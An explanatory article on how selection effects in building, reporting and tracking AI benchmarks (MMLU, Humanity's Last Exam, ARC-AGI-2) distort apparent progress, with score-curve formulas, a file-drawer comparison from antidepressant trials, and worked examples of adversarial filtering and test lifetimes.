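# Selection effects in which AI benchmarks get built, reported and tracked

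## What a benchmark score is and where selection enters

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a new system, and analysts plot the scores over time to estimate how fast AI is improving. These charts show only a small part of the scores that could exist. People decide which tests to write, which results to announce and which old tests to keep following, and those decisions are often partly based on how well AI systems are doing. Statisticians call the resulting distortions selection effects. Some can make progress look faster than it is and others can make it look slower, so their net effect is not obvious.

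### Benchmarks, leaderboards and harnesses

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, defines an AI benchmark as a combination of test data and a metric, the rule that turns a system's answers into a number. The combination represents some task or ability, and a community of researchers has typically chosen it as a shared basis for comparison. Selection is therefore part of the definition, because a set of questions becomes a benchmark only when enough people choose to use it.

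One benchmark, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), tests language models, which are the programs behind chatbots and learn from large amounts of text. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) describes it as about 16,000 multiple-choice questions across 57 academic subjects. Each question has four options, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Random guessing earns about 25%, so the useful part of the scale starts there.

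A leaderboard ranks models by their score on a benchmark, and the best result so far is called the state of the art. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored 86.4% on MMLU, was a frontier model when it was released in March 2023 but is no longer one.

Testing a model on a benchmark requires software that gives it each question, collects the reply and marks it. This layer is called the harness, and it includes the prompts, the tools and memory the model may use, the number of attempts and the budget. Changing the harness can change the score. In 2024 OpenAI announced an MMLU score of 88.7% for GPT-4o, using a prompt that made the model reason step by step before it answered. Chan points out that the same model got 87.2% under the method OpenAI applied to every other model in the comparison. That 1.5-point difference is bigger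 than the 0.4 points by which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had beaten GPT-4's published score a few months earlier.

The number of attempts can matter much more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored a little over 67% on a group of hard competition math problems but solved each problem at least once in four tries. The same model would have scored 100% under a rule that gave credit for any success in four tries.

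### Selection effects, with a case from medicine

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the way cases were chosen is related to the thing being measured. In a well-known example from medicine, a company runs several trials of a drug against a placebo. It submits the trials that show a benefit to a journal, but often leaves the null results, which show no clear benefit, unpublished. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named this the "file drawer problem" in 1979, as Sparks (2009) recounts in *Prying Open the File Drawer*.

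Outsiders normally can't see unpublished results. Antidepressant trials are an exception, because companies that want approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must give it the results of all their mid-stage and late-stage trials. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, compared the FDA's files with the journals for 74 trials of 12 drugs. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 trials with negative or doubtful results, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a form that conveyed a positive outcome, and only 3 were reported as negative or doubtful. A doctor who read the journals would have concluded that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51% positive. The drugs' average effect looked 32% larger in the journals than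 in the FDA's files.

Some of that was spin, but leaving out the missing trials would have badly misled readers even without it. If the journals had reported all 51 published trials accurately, 37 of them, or 73%, would still have been positive.

Missing results distort the published average when publication depends on the outcome. If trials went unpublished at random, doctors would lose information, but the average of the remaining results would be about right. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, a systematic review, found that 20.5% of 347 trials approved in 2016 made no results available. These gaps probably aren't random. According to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, trials without a significant result are more likely to stay unpublished, mainly because investigators and sponsors, who have a stake in the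 result, don't submit them.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants, whose makers ran their trials under stricter rules on registration and reporting. Journals had reported 15 of 15 positive trials faithfully, against 7 of 15 negative ones, and the average effect was inflated by half as much as in the earlier comparison. The sample is small, but it suggests the bias shrinks when outsiders can see what is missing. AI developers have no comparable general duty to register each benchmark run before they know the result, so nobody can check announced scores against a complete record. Estimates of the bias in AI therefore have to rely on less direct evidence.

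### Three places where AI scores are open to selection

The earliest choice is which tests to build. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems. In a typical one, reprinted in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to work out the total (72). OpenAI's researchers built the set to diagnose the failures of existing models, and even the largest did poorly on it. That was a sensible purpose, but it made the test's difficulty depend on what models were bad at in 2021. Four years later, publicly available models were solving more than 95% of competition problems up to the middle of Epoch AI's difficulty scale, which are well beyond grade-school level.

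Developers then choose which results to report from dozens of benchmarks, and Chan thinks the easiest way to make a model look good is to concentrate on those where it beats the competition. An outsider can rarely tell why a score is missing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists MMLU among the benchmarks in the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For two later models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) records no MMLU score. It attributes this partly to several frontier models already scoring above 90%, which leaves the test little power to separate them. But it also warns that a developer may drop a benchmark because of cost, strategy or market positioning.

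Then somebody has to decide which tests to keep in the data from which trends are drawn. Epoch AI runs a public collection of benchmark results, and it gives priority to benchmarks that are not yet saturated, meaning roughly that top models still fall well short of the maximum. For a reader who wants to compare this month's models, that is the right policy. For a reader who wants to know the speed of progress it is less innocent, because the tests on which models improved fastest are the ones that lose priority soonest. (The collection does still hold older tests, MMLU among them.)

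Such data has large gaps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used Epoch AI's collection to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. The collection had only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, so about four in five were missing. Many of the gaps have ordinary explanations, such as a model going out of use before the benchmark existed. But when models go out of use and when benchmarks are written both depend on how capable models are at the time, which is what the scores are supposed to measure.

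A score can mislead for two other common reasons, neither of which is a selection effect in this sense. Test questions can leak into a model's training text, so that the model answers from memory. A test can also fail to measure what its name implies, as when a bar exam stands in for a lawyer's work. Researchers can look for either fault in one benchmark at a time, whereas selection can distort a trend even when every score in it is sound.

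### The score curve

How much damage the choice of test can do depends on how scores respond to ability. Ho and colleagues use a simple formula for this:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the score is 50%. The slope α reflects how tightly the tasks cluster in difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, a small gain in capability can take a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them, so α is high and the curve is steep. If the tasks range from easy to very hard, α is low and the score rises slowly with capability.

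Suppose that α is 4 (a number for illustration only, since Ho and colleagues estimate a separate slope for each benchmark) and that a model improves by 0.5 units. That is a bit less than a year of progress at the frontier, which Ho and colleagues put at 0.55 units a year on data from 2023 onwards. The same improvement shows up very differently on three tests:

| Where the model stands | C − D, before and after | Score before | Score after | Gain |
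|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the test | −1.5 to −1.0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1.6 points |
| Level with the test | −0.25 to +0.25 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46.2 points |
| Far above the test | +1.0 to +1.5 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 points |

On a test of 50 questions, 1.6 points is less than one question. Someone who watched only the very hard test or only the very easy one would conclude that there had been almost no progress, while someone who watched the middle one would report a large improvement. Ho and colleagues give real examples of tests that are too hard or too easy to show a difference. The first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much the better model. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both ace WinoGrande, a test of common sense from 2019.

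Analysts invert the formula to estimate capability from scores: C − D = (1/α) ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the score. With α at 4, the step from 50% to 51% is 0.01 units of capability, or about a week of frontier progress at the rate above. The step from 98% to 99% is 0.18 units, or nearly four months. A small error in a score, from a flawed question or a better prompt, therefore distorts the capability estimate much more near the ends of the curve than in the middle.

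The slope α determines how long a test stays useful. A model's score rises from 10% to 90% as its capability increases by about 4.4/α units. At the same rate of progress, that takes two years when α is 4 (1.1 units) and eight years when α is 1 (4.4 units). A benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty could therefore track progress for much longer than one whose tasks are all about equally hard, though its score would move less each year.

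Real tests depart from the curve in fairly predictable ways. Random guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, which raises the midpoint to 62.5%, and errors in the answer key can keep the best possible score below 100%.

The bigger simplification is that C is a single number. Ho and colleagues say that no one number can capture what a model can do, and that they chose it because it was the simplest thing to try. Even so, for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted curve accounts for about 71% of the variation in scores on average. But Anthropic's Claude models tend to do better than the curve predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and worse on GeoBench, which tests the ability to work out where a picture comes from. Choosing benchmarks therefore means choosing which skills count as well as how hard the questions are. A chart made mostly of coding tests and a chart made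 mostly of image tests could show the same models improving at different speeds.

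## Building tests just beyond what current models can do

Designers usually make a new benchmark hard for the best models of the day. The score curve is flat at both ends, so a test can be too hard or too easy to rank models. As models improve, a test that is too hard today may separate them next year, but one that is already too easy never will. A low starting score also keeps a test useful for longer. On a test with a slope of 4, the best model takes about one more year to reach 90% if the launch score is 10% instead of 50%.

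Benchmarks on which models start with low scores have become harder to build. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, said on the group's podcast that it used to be almost too easy to make a benchmark on which models started at zero. His colleague Tom Adamczewski has since worked on MirrorCode, in which a model must rebuild an existing program by reading its documentation and running it, without seeing the source code. He meant it to be very hard, but models could already do a large part of it before its release.

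Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls the old recipe for a reasoning test obsolete. That recipe was a text-only task that software can grade and that human experts can do in a few hours, and do better than models. The article recommends giving up at least one of these features and looking for places where models still struggle. In one trial, Epoch AI's staff laid out and labeled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models scored around 40%. Designers who follow this advice choose the type of task by what models are bad at, so selection starts before anyone has written a question.

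A low launch score also helps a test get noticed. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, charted models' low scores on their new benchmark beside much higher scores on older ones, and described the contrast as "demonstrating its effectiveness". Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, list the exam among the 15 benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted most in their 2025 release announcements. Its breadth and well-known backers probably helped too.

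### How Humanity's Last Exam screened its questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects. One is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, organized the exam. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

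Before a contributor could submit a question, the organizers' software tested it on four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. It also tested text-only questions on o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

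Next, people with graduate degrees in the relevant field gave each question one to three reviews and helped its author improve it. Organizers and expert reviewers then approved the final set. The organizers also kept a private set of questions to check whether models had overfitted to the public ones. After the release, they paid for reports of errors. They also removed questions that a model could answer only with a web search, if a human check confirmed that the answer was easy to find.

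Phan and colleagues then tested eight models on the finished exam. Four of them had helped to screen the questions:

| Model | Used to screen questions? | Launch score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% (text-only questions) |
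| o3-mini (high effort) | No | 13.4% (text-only questions) |

Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are "partially by design" and warn that small rises near zero are weak evidence of progress. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so a model that guessed on those and failed everything else would score up to 4.8%. GPT-4o scored lower, perhaps because the screen favored questions with a tempting wrong option. Phan and colleagues also wrote that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025.

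### What happens when the same model sits the test again

Adversarial filtering keeps only the questions that chosen models got wrong. This lowers scores for two reasons. Some of the questions it keeps are beyond the models, as the designer intends. Others are questions the models can sometimes answer but happened to miss during filtering, and the models will get some of these right on a second run. This is regression to the mean: cases selected for an extreme result tend to be less extreme when measured again.

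A test designer might start with 100 questions and a model that always solves 50 of them, solves 30 of them half the time, and never solves the other 20. The designer runs the model once on each question and keeps the ones it fails.

| Type of question | Number in pool | Chance of a right answer | Kept after first run | Right on second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 50 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
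| Solved half the time | 30 | 50% | 15 | 7.5 |
| Never solved | 20 | 0% | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 65% on average | 35 | 7.5 |

The model scored 65% on the pool and zero on the 35 questions that the designer kept, because the designer kept only the ones it got wrong. If the same model is run again, it should get 7.5 of the 35 right on average, or about 21%.

Suppose another developer releases a model that would also score 65% on the pool, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first model's. The 35 questions are no harder for it than any others, so it scores 65% on them. A reader would see one model at 21% and an equally able one at 65%. If the analyst inverted the score curve with a slope of 4, that gap would equal 0.48 units of capability, or about ten months of frontier progress. Real models share much of their training text and get many of the same questions wrong, so a real second model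 should score somewhere between 21% and 65%.

More screening shrinks the part that is due to luck. If w is the share of the pool that a type of question makes up, p is the model's chance of solving it, and the designer keeps only questions that the model fails k times in a row, then

expected score on a rerun = Σ w·p·(1 − p)^k / Σ w·(1 − p)^k

In the example, this gives 21% for one run, 14% for two and 4% for four. Screening with several similar models has much the same effect as screening with several runs of one model. This may be why the four screening models, which had all failed nearly every question during screening, rose only to between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished HLE.

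It is harder to say how much the four models not used for screening benefited. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the screening models' mistakes, they should have done about as well on HLE as on the unfiltered submissions. Grok 2's 3.0% suggests nothing like that happened, since three of the screening models beat it. DeepSeek-R1 beat o1 by 0.7 points on the text-only questions. The most obvious possible beneficiary is o3-mini, which scored 13.4% on those questions against o1's 7.8%. Its lead came mostly from mathematics (18.6% against 7.4%) and physics (15.3% against 6.9%). It tied with o1 on computer science and scored lower on chemistry and the humanities. If screening had put o1 at a general disadvantage, o1 should have been held back in every subject, so much of o3-mini's lead was probably a real gain in mathematical skill. This is a fairly weak test, because OpenAI made both models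 and they may well share mistakes.

### Filtered tests and the ranking of models

Researchers worried about these problems well before HLE. In 2021, models had little room left to improve on the language-understanding benchmarks of the time, and Samuel Bowman and George Dahl were among those calling for new ways to build tests that were both hard and reliable. One candidate was filtering. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested it on four existing datasets with 18 models, all far weaker than today's.

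The AFLite algorithm trains many simple classifiers on the internal representations that one model, called the adversary, produces for random parts of a dataset. It removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats until few such questions remain. In a test of 18 models, most scored between 80% and 90% on the full set of MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the questions left after filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, where random guessing would score about 33%.

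The filter lowered some scores more than others. Models that shared a pretrained base with the adversary nearly always fell several places in the ranking, and they never rose. ANLI, a dataset of questions that people wrote to fool a particular model, gave a similar result. Its second and third rounds targeted RoBERTa-Large, which scored well below chance on those questions, while most other models scored about at chance. Phang and colleagues advised against measuring a test's difficulty with the model that helped build it.

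A defender of filtering can accept all this and still say that the test ranks later models fairly. Nobody used those models to pick the questions, so none of them scores lower because of its own unlucky misses. If the remaining questions are good, the model that solves more of them is the better one, and someone choosing between two new models has no reason to care that the scores of earlier ones, such as GPT-4o, started out too low.

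That argument is right about the special penalty, but it depends on later models being about equally distant from the ones used for screening. A developer's next model may inherit mistakes from its predecessor, for example through shared training data, while a rival's model may not. In the 2021 experiments, the ranking still changed with the choice of adversary when Phang and colleagues ignored the cases where both models had the same base. Some of that change was probably noise, because the filtered scores on MNLI all fell between about 35% and 45%, where a few questions either way could move a model several places. On two commonsense datasets, where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher.

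So the defense seems sound once scores are well above the floor, and it is stronger when the questions were screened with models from several developers, as HLE's were. But it doesn't apply to the early part of a progress chart, which compares models used to screen the questions with models that weren't. Readers need that comparison to judge how fast models are improving, rather than how this year's models rank.

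### Does a model-failure screen collect wrong answers?

Every model may fail a question because it is hard or because its answer key is wrong. If the key is wrong, the software marks a model's correct answer as a failure, and the question passes the screen.

A screen that lets through fewer than one attempt in five can turn a tolerable error rate into a serious one. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts logged for HLE had a wrong key, and that nearly all of those got through. About 2,100 of the 13,000 surviving questions, or 16%, would then be faulty. The actual increase is probably smaller, because some attempts were revised versions of the same question and human reviewers will have caught some errors afterwards.

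Human reviewers did not have to verify a question's full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes, so the review could miss wrong answers. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published an audit of HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how the audit combined one of the company's own agents with independent experts. About 30% of the official answers conflicted directly with peer-reviewed research, about 50% had support, and about 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos thinks the likely cause of the conflicts is the way the organizers selected questions. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

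Phan and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They had audited two samples of 200 questions before release, removing or revising suspect questions after the first. They estimated the final rate of expert disagreement for the public set at 15.4%. A new review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%, which rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method. In several cases, they say, one reviewer settled the matter by citing a decades-old paper or a basic concept the others had missed. Some questions also draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search would not find. They announced a version called HLE-Rolling, which they will update as people report errors.

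The reply explains a good part of the gap between the two audits. A conflict with a published paper doesn't prove that a key is wrong, and a single reviewer can be mistaken. But the organizers' method also has a weakness, since it let question writers with prizes and co-authorship at stake defend their own disputed questions. Even 15.4% is a lot. If all those keys were wrong, a model that knew every answer would score about 85%, and progress on HLE would appear to stall there for reasons unrelated to the models.

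Neither audit can show that the screen caused the errors, because neither measured the error rate among the questions the screen removed because models answered them correctly. The 2021 experiments by Phang and colleagues allow a similar comparison, because five people had labeled each validation question in MNLI and in a similar dataset called SNLI. The annotators agreed at a high rate on the questions that the filter removed first. They agreed less on the questions that it kept, and agreement fell further as the adversary got stronger. The data could not show whether the disputed questions were mislabeled, ambiguous or just difficult, but they clearly made up a larger share of the questions left after filtering. Adding more models to the screen would not help, since every adversary had this effect.

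### ARC-AGI-2 and screening by human success

ARC-AGI-2 achieved low launch scores in a different way. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a colored grid before and after an unstated rule has changed it, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The first version, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on it at an estimated cost of $200 per task, and 88% at $20,000 per task.

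By then its designers were already preparing a successor. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) explain in *ARC-AGI-2* that work began in late 2021, after a contest had exposed a flaw in the original. The best entry solved 20% of the hidden tasks, but the entries combined solved 49%, mostly by brute-force search through possible programs. Nearly half the test might therefore be solvable with computing power alone. The new tasks combine several rules, or make each step depend on the one before. Some use symbols whose meaning the test-taker has to work out from the puzzle. The designers knew from experience that frontier models struggled with this last kind.

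The designers aimed at the models' weak points, but they used people to select the tasks. Chollet and colleagues describe no step at which a model's wrong answer decided whether a task stayed in. The designers paid 407 volunteers to try 1,848 test items in supervised sessions, and a task went forward only if at least two people, working independently, had solved some part of it within their first two attempts. Tasks that most people found easy went into a training set, which does not count towards scores. The designers then balanced the public and hidden sets so that average human accuracy on them differed by no more than one percentage point.

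At least two ordinary testers had solved each task in the final evaluation sets. This requirement protects the answer key, because a wrong answer would remain only if two testers independently made the same mistake. It also avoids the regression effect in the worked example, since no task was kept because a model happened to do badly on it. People took longer on the new tasks. Chollet and colleagues report an average of 2.7 minutes per completed task. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the next version, gives about 5 minutes for the new tasks and about 30 seconds for the original ones.

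ARC-AGI-2 was so hard that at first it could not rank the systems tested on it. In May 2025, o3 scored 53.0% on the original benchmark and o3-mini 34.5%, but both scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The winner of the 2020 contest, a search program with no language model, scored 17.0% on the original and 1.6% on the new one. Seven systems whose scores had spanned 39 points on the original all scored between 0.9% and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise, so the benchmark showed only that the models of that month had failed.

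Scores rose within months. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on these puzzles, gives the results of the public contest that closed in November 2025. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03%. The ARChitects, whose 2024 system had scored 2.5% in May, came second with 16.53%. The May and November figures come from different hidden sets, though the designers had matched them for human difficulty. The rise is too large to be luck on a rerun, but entrants had spent months building systems for this one format, which is a narrower achievement than getting better at reasoning in general.

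The contest figures are also a poor guide to what the best AI systems could do by then. Each entry had to attempt 240 tasks within 12 hours on four modest graphics processors with no internet connection, which ruled out the large commercial models. The 24% is a score for small, specialized systems with limited time and computing power, so a chart that put it next to o3's 3.0% would compare two different kinds of system.

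## What a succession of new tests can show about the speed of progress

Once models do well on a benchmark, designers release a harder one and scores start again near the bottom, as they did when ARC-AGI-2 followed ARC-AGI. Over a few years, the charts show one line after another climbing from a few percent towards 90%, so AI seems always to be improving fast. A skeptic could reply that the designers create this impression, because if each new test is just too hard for current models, models will always seem to be catching up, however fast they are really improving.

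The score curve makes it possible to check this claim, because it separates what the designer chooses from what the models do.

### How long a test lasts

Let r be the capability that the best model gains each year. Let δ be the margin by which a new test's difficulty exceeds the best model's capability at launch. After t years, the best model's capability minus the test's difficulty is rt − δ, so the best score is

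score = σ(α(rt − δ))

The score reaches 90% when α(rt − δ) equals ln(0.9/0.1), which is ln 9, or about 2.2. Solving for t gives the time from launch to 90%:

T = (δ + ln 9/α)/r

The best model needs δ/r years to reach 50% and another ln 9/(αr) years to get from there to 90%.

Ho and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67 around their rate of 0.55 units a year. Their scale fixes the slope of WinoGrande at 1, so the illustrative slope of 4 describes a test whose scores respond to capability four times as sharply. If the best model scores 5% at launch, δ is (ln 19)/4, or 0.74 units. Getting from 50% to 90% takes another 0.55 units. T is therefore 1.29/0.55, or about 2.3 years (1.9 to 2.9 years across the confidence interval). Changing one number at a time gives:

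| Case | r | α | Score at launch | δ | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.55 | 4 | 5% | 0.74 | 2.3 |
| Progress twice as fast | 1.10 | 4 | 5% | 0.74 | 1.2 |
| Slope twice as steep | 0.55 | 8 | 5% | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| Easier at launch | 0.55 | 4 | 20% | 0.35 | 1.6 |
| Harder at launch | 0.55 | 4 | 1% | 1.15 | 3.1 |

Doubling the speed of progress halves the test's life, but so does writing tasks that are closer together in difficulty. The two charts would match on every date, not just at the end. This is easier to see if the formula uses the launch score s instead of δ:

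T = (ln 9 + ln((1 − s)/s))/(αr)

Here α and r appear only as a product, so an analyst who has only the best scores on one test can estimate αr but not α or r separately.

Running the same models on several tests shows which tests have steeper slopes, but it only gives the slopes relative to one another. If every slope doubled while every capability and difficulty halved, the predicted scores would stay the same, so Ho and colleagues had to fix one benchmark's slope by hand. They also warn that seeing many benchmarks saturate in quick succession can be misleading, since an observer usually knows neither the slopes nor the benchmarks' relative difficulty.

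Newer benchmarks may well have steeper slopes. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, reran the code for Epoch AI's capability index, which gives each model a single score estimated by the method of Ho and colleagues. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. The ratio was about 2 when he turned off a setting that pulls the estimates towards zero. If slopes rose by half, a test that starts at 5% would now reach 90% in about 1.6 years instead of 2.3, with no change in r.

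Lewis acknowledges that the evidence for this is rough. He picked the 2024 cutoff for convenience and looked up some missing release dates. Older benchmarks may also look flatter than they are, because most models in the data score near the top, where the curve is hard to fit.

### Designers who aim for a fixed lifetime

The margin δ depends partly on designers' taste and the advice they get. People who build benchmarks often hear that launch scores should be as low as possible, according to *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, a post by the blogger shash42 that quotes such advice from Ofir Press, a co-creator of the coding benchmark SWE-bench. The post argues against the advice on the grounds that developers will eventually find the simplest way to raise the score, which has repeatedly turned out not to be the skill people thought the test measured. But the advice appeals to designers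 who don't want to replace their benchmark within a year.

A designer who wants a test to last L years can choose the margin to match:

δ = rL − ln 9/α

With a two-year target and a slope of 4, the results are:

| Progress a year (r) | Margin (δ) | Score at launch | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.275 | 0.00 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 10% | 2 |
| 1.10 | 1.65 | 0.1% | 2 |

The fastest progress in this table is four times as fast as the slowest, but every test lasts two years. Judging the speed of progress by how long tests last would therefore miss this difference, which shows up in the launch scores instead.

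Launch scores, however, are poor evidence of a speed-up. On a test of 50 questions, a score of 10% is five correct answers, and a score of 0.1% is impossible. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, but even there 0.1% is only two or three correct answers, and a model could get far more than that by guessing. Screening questions against current models also lowers the launch score for reasons unrelated to r.

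More elaborate methods may not catch a speed-up under these conditions. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling of r and found that their method could detect it within two or three months if the scores weren't too noisy. In the simulation, however, benchmark difficulty kept rising at the old pace, as if designers hadn't responded to the faster progress. The simulation also kept only scores between 5% and 95%, which would exclude a launch score of 0.1%. When there was no acceleration, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average.

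Real designers would struggle to hold lifetimes fixed, because they have to guess r in advance. If they plan for a rate of r* and the actual rate is r, the test lasts

T = L × r*/r

A test that its designers expected to last two years would last one if progress turned out twice as fast, and four if it turned out half as fast. The gap between expected and actual lifetime is therefore informative even when the average lifetime of tests isn't. For example, Humanity's Last Exam forecast that models could plausibly pass 50% on the test by the end of 2025. Starting from o1's launch score of 8.0%, a slope of 4 and a rate of 0.55 would give about 1.1 years, so on those numbers the forecast implied something close to the usual pace. Recording such a forecast lets later readers compare it with the result, but most charts show only the result.

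Designers also have to be able to write the test. At the doubled rate, a test needs a margin of 1.65 units to last two years, which is as much as the frontier gained in three years at the old rate. Designers have to think of tasks that far out of reach and check the answers, which Epoch AI's benchmark builders already find harder than they used to. Where designers can't keep up, lifetimes will shorten as progress speeds up, so readers can again learn something about progress from them.

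### If progress stopped

When r is zero, T has no finite value, because a score that starts at 5% stays at 5%. Designers could keep publishing new tests, but models would not beat any of them, and nobody would need to replace a test that still had nearly all its headroom. A long run of tests that models go on to beat is therefore evidence that r is above zero, however the designers choose their margins.

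A succession of new tests that models keep climbing is better evidence that progress is above zero than of how fast it is. A climb from 5% to 90% takes about 5.1/α units of capability, where α is the test's slope. That is 1.3 units at a slope of 4 and about 0.6 at a slope of 8, so if designers keep making steeper tests, models can keep climbing them with less and less progress. Suppose the first test has a slope of 4 and capability rises by 0.55 units a year, and that with each new test the slope doubles and the rate of progress halves. Every test then lasts 2.3 years and every chart looks the same. After ten tests and 23 years, capability has risen by only 2.6 units, which would have taken under five years at the original rate, and it would never rise much further.

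The example is absurd when carried as far as a tenth test, which would need a slope of about 2,000 and therefore thousands of questions of practically identical difficulty. A single much harder test, left in place from the start, would also expose the slowdown, since scores on it would stay near zero. But one doubling of the slope is plausible, and Lewis's figures suggest that something like it may already have happened. Over a few years, that could hide a halving of the rate of progress.

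Scores can also rise without any gain in capability, because of leaked questions, bigger computing budgets or regression to the mean on filtered tests. Even with these effects, models are unlikely to beat one new test after another for years without improving, but each effect can make progress look faster than it is.

### The skeptic's argument, premise by premise

Designers try to place each new test a little beyond the best models, as the argument claims, but they often miss. Some launch scores are below 1%, and models could already do much of MirrorCode before its release. With a slope of 4 and steady progress, a test that starts at 1% lasts almost twice as long as one that starts at 20%, so these misses make test lifetimes noisy. The margin between new tests and the best models could hide a change in the speed of progress only if it changed along with that speed, which is a much stronger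 assumption than that designers like hard tests.

The height of the climb on a benchmark chart does not show how fast AI is improving, but the time the climb takes can. The skeptic's best point is that every chart will show the same climb. A rise from 5% to 90% is 85 points whether AI is improving quickly or slowly, and the test's designer chose that range. But if capability grew by only 0.1 units a year, the climb would take almost 13 years, which nobody would call rapid. The designer could shorten it only by making the test steeper or starting it closer to the frontier.

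The skeptic then adds that designers keep supplying new tests, so models are always beating something. If people publish ten tests a year, then in the long run models beat ten tests a year at any constant speed of progress above zero. Faster progress only reduces the number of tests that are unbeaten at any time, which would be about 23 in the starting case above and about 12 at double the speed. A count of beaten benchmarks therefore mostly measures how many benchmarks people wrote a few years earlier. Lewis describes an explosion of new benchmarks around 2024, which would have led to more headlines about beaten benchmarks later even if r had stayed the same. The number of unbeaten tests is more informative, provided that people keep track of it.

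The skeptic's premises don't imply that the charts would show constant, rapid progress even if AI were slowing down. If margins and slopes stay the same, a slowdown makes tests last longer. Designers who aim for a fixed lifetime would hide the longer lifetimes, but they would have to launch tests at scores closer to 50%, where scores are easiest to read. The same policy hides an acceleration much better, because launch scores then fall towards zero. So if designers choose margins to match the pace of progress, the charts are more likely to conceal a speed-up than a slowdown. If the charts do overstate progress, steeper slopes are the better explanation.

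### Scores without natural units

The calculations so far treat capability as a quantity with units, so that 0.55 units this year is as much progress as 0.55 units last year. Many critics reject that assumption. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that most benchmark scores have no natural units, so they don't support the arithmetic people do on them when looking for speed-ups or extending trend lines.

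A typical benchmark mixes different kinds of tasks, and the designer's choice of tasks decides how many points each kind of improvement is worth. Lizka illustrates this with FrontierMath, whose original levels have 300 problems. If 60 of them depend on one missing skill, a model that acquires the skill gains 20 percentage points at once. The chart would look the same if the model had become much better at mathematics in general. Someone would have to look at the problems themselves to tell which had happened, and the conclusion would then rest mostly on the problems rather than the score.

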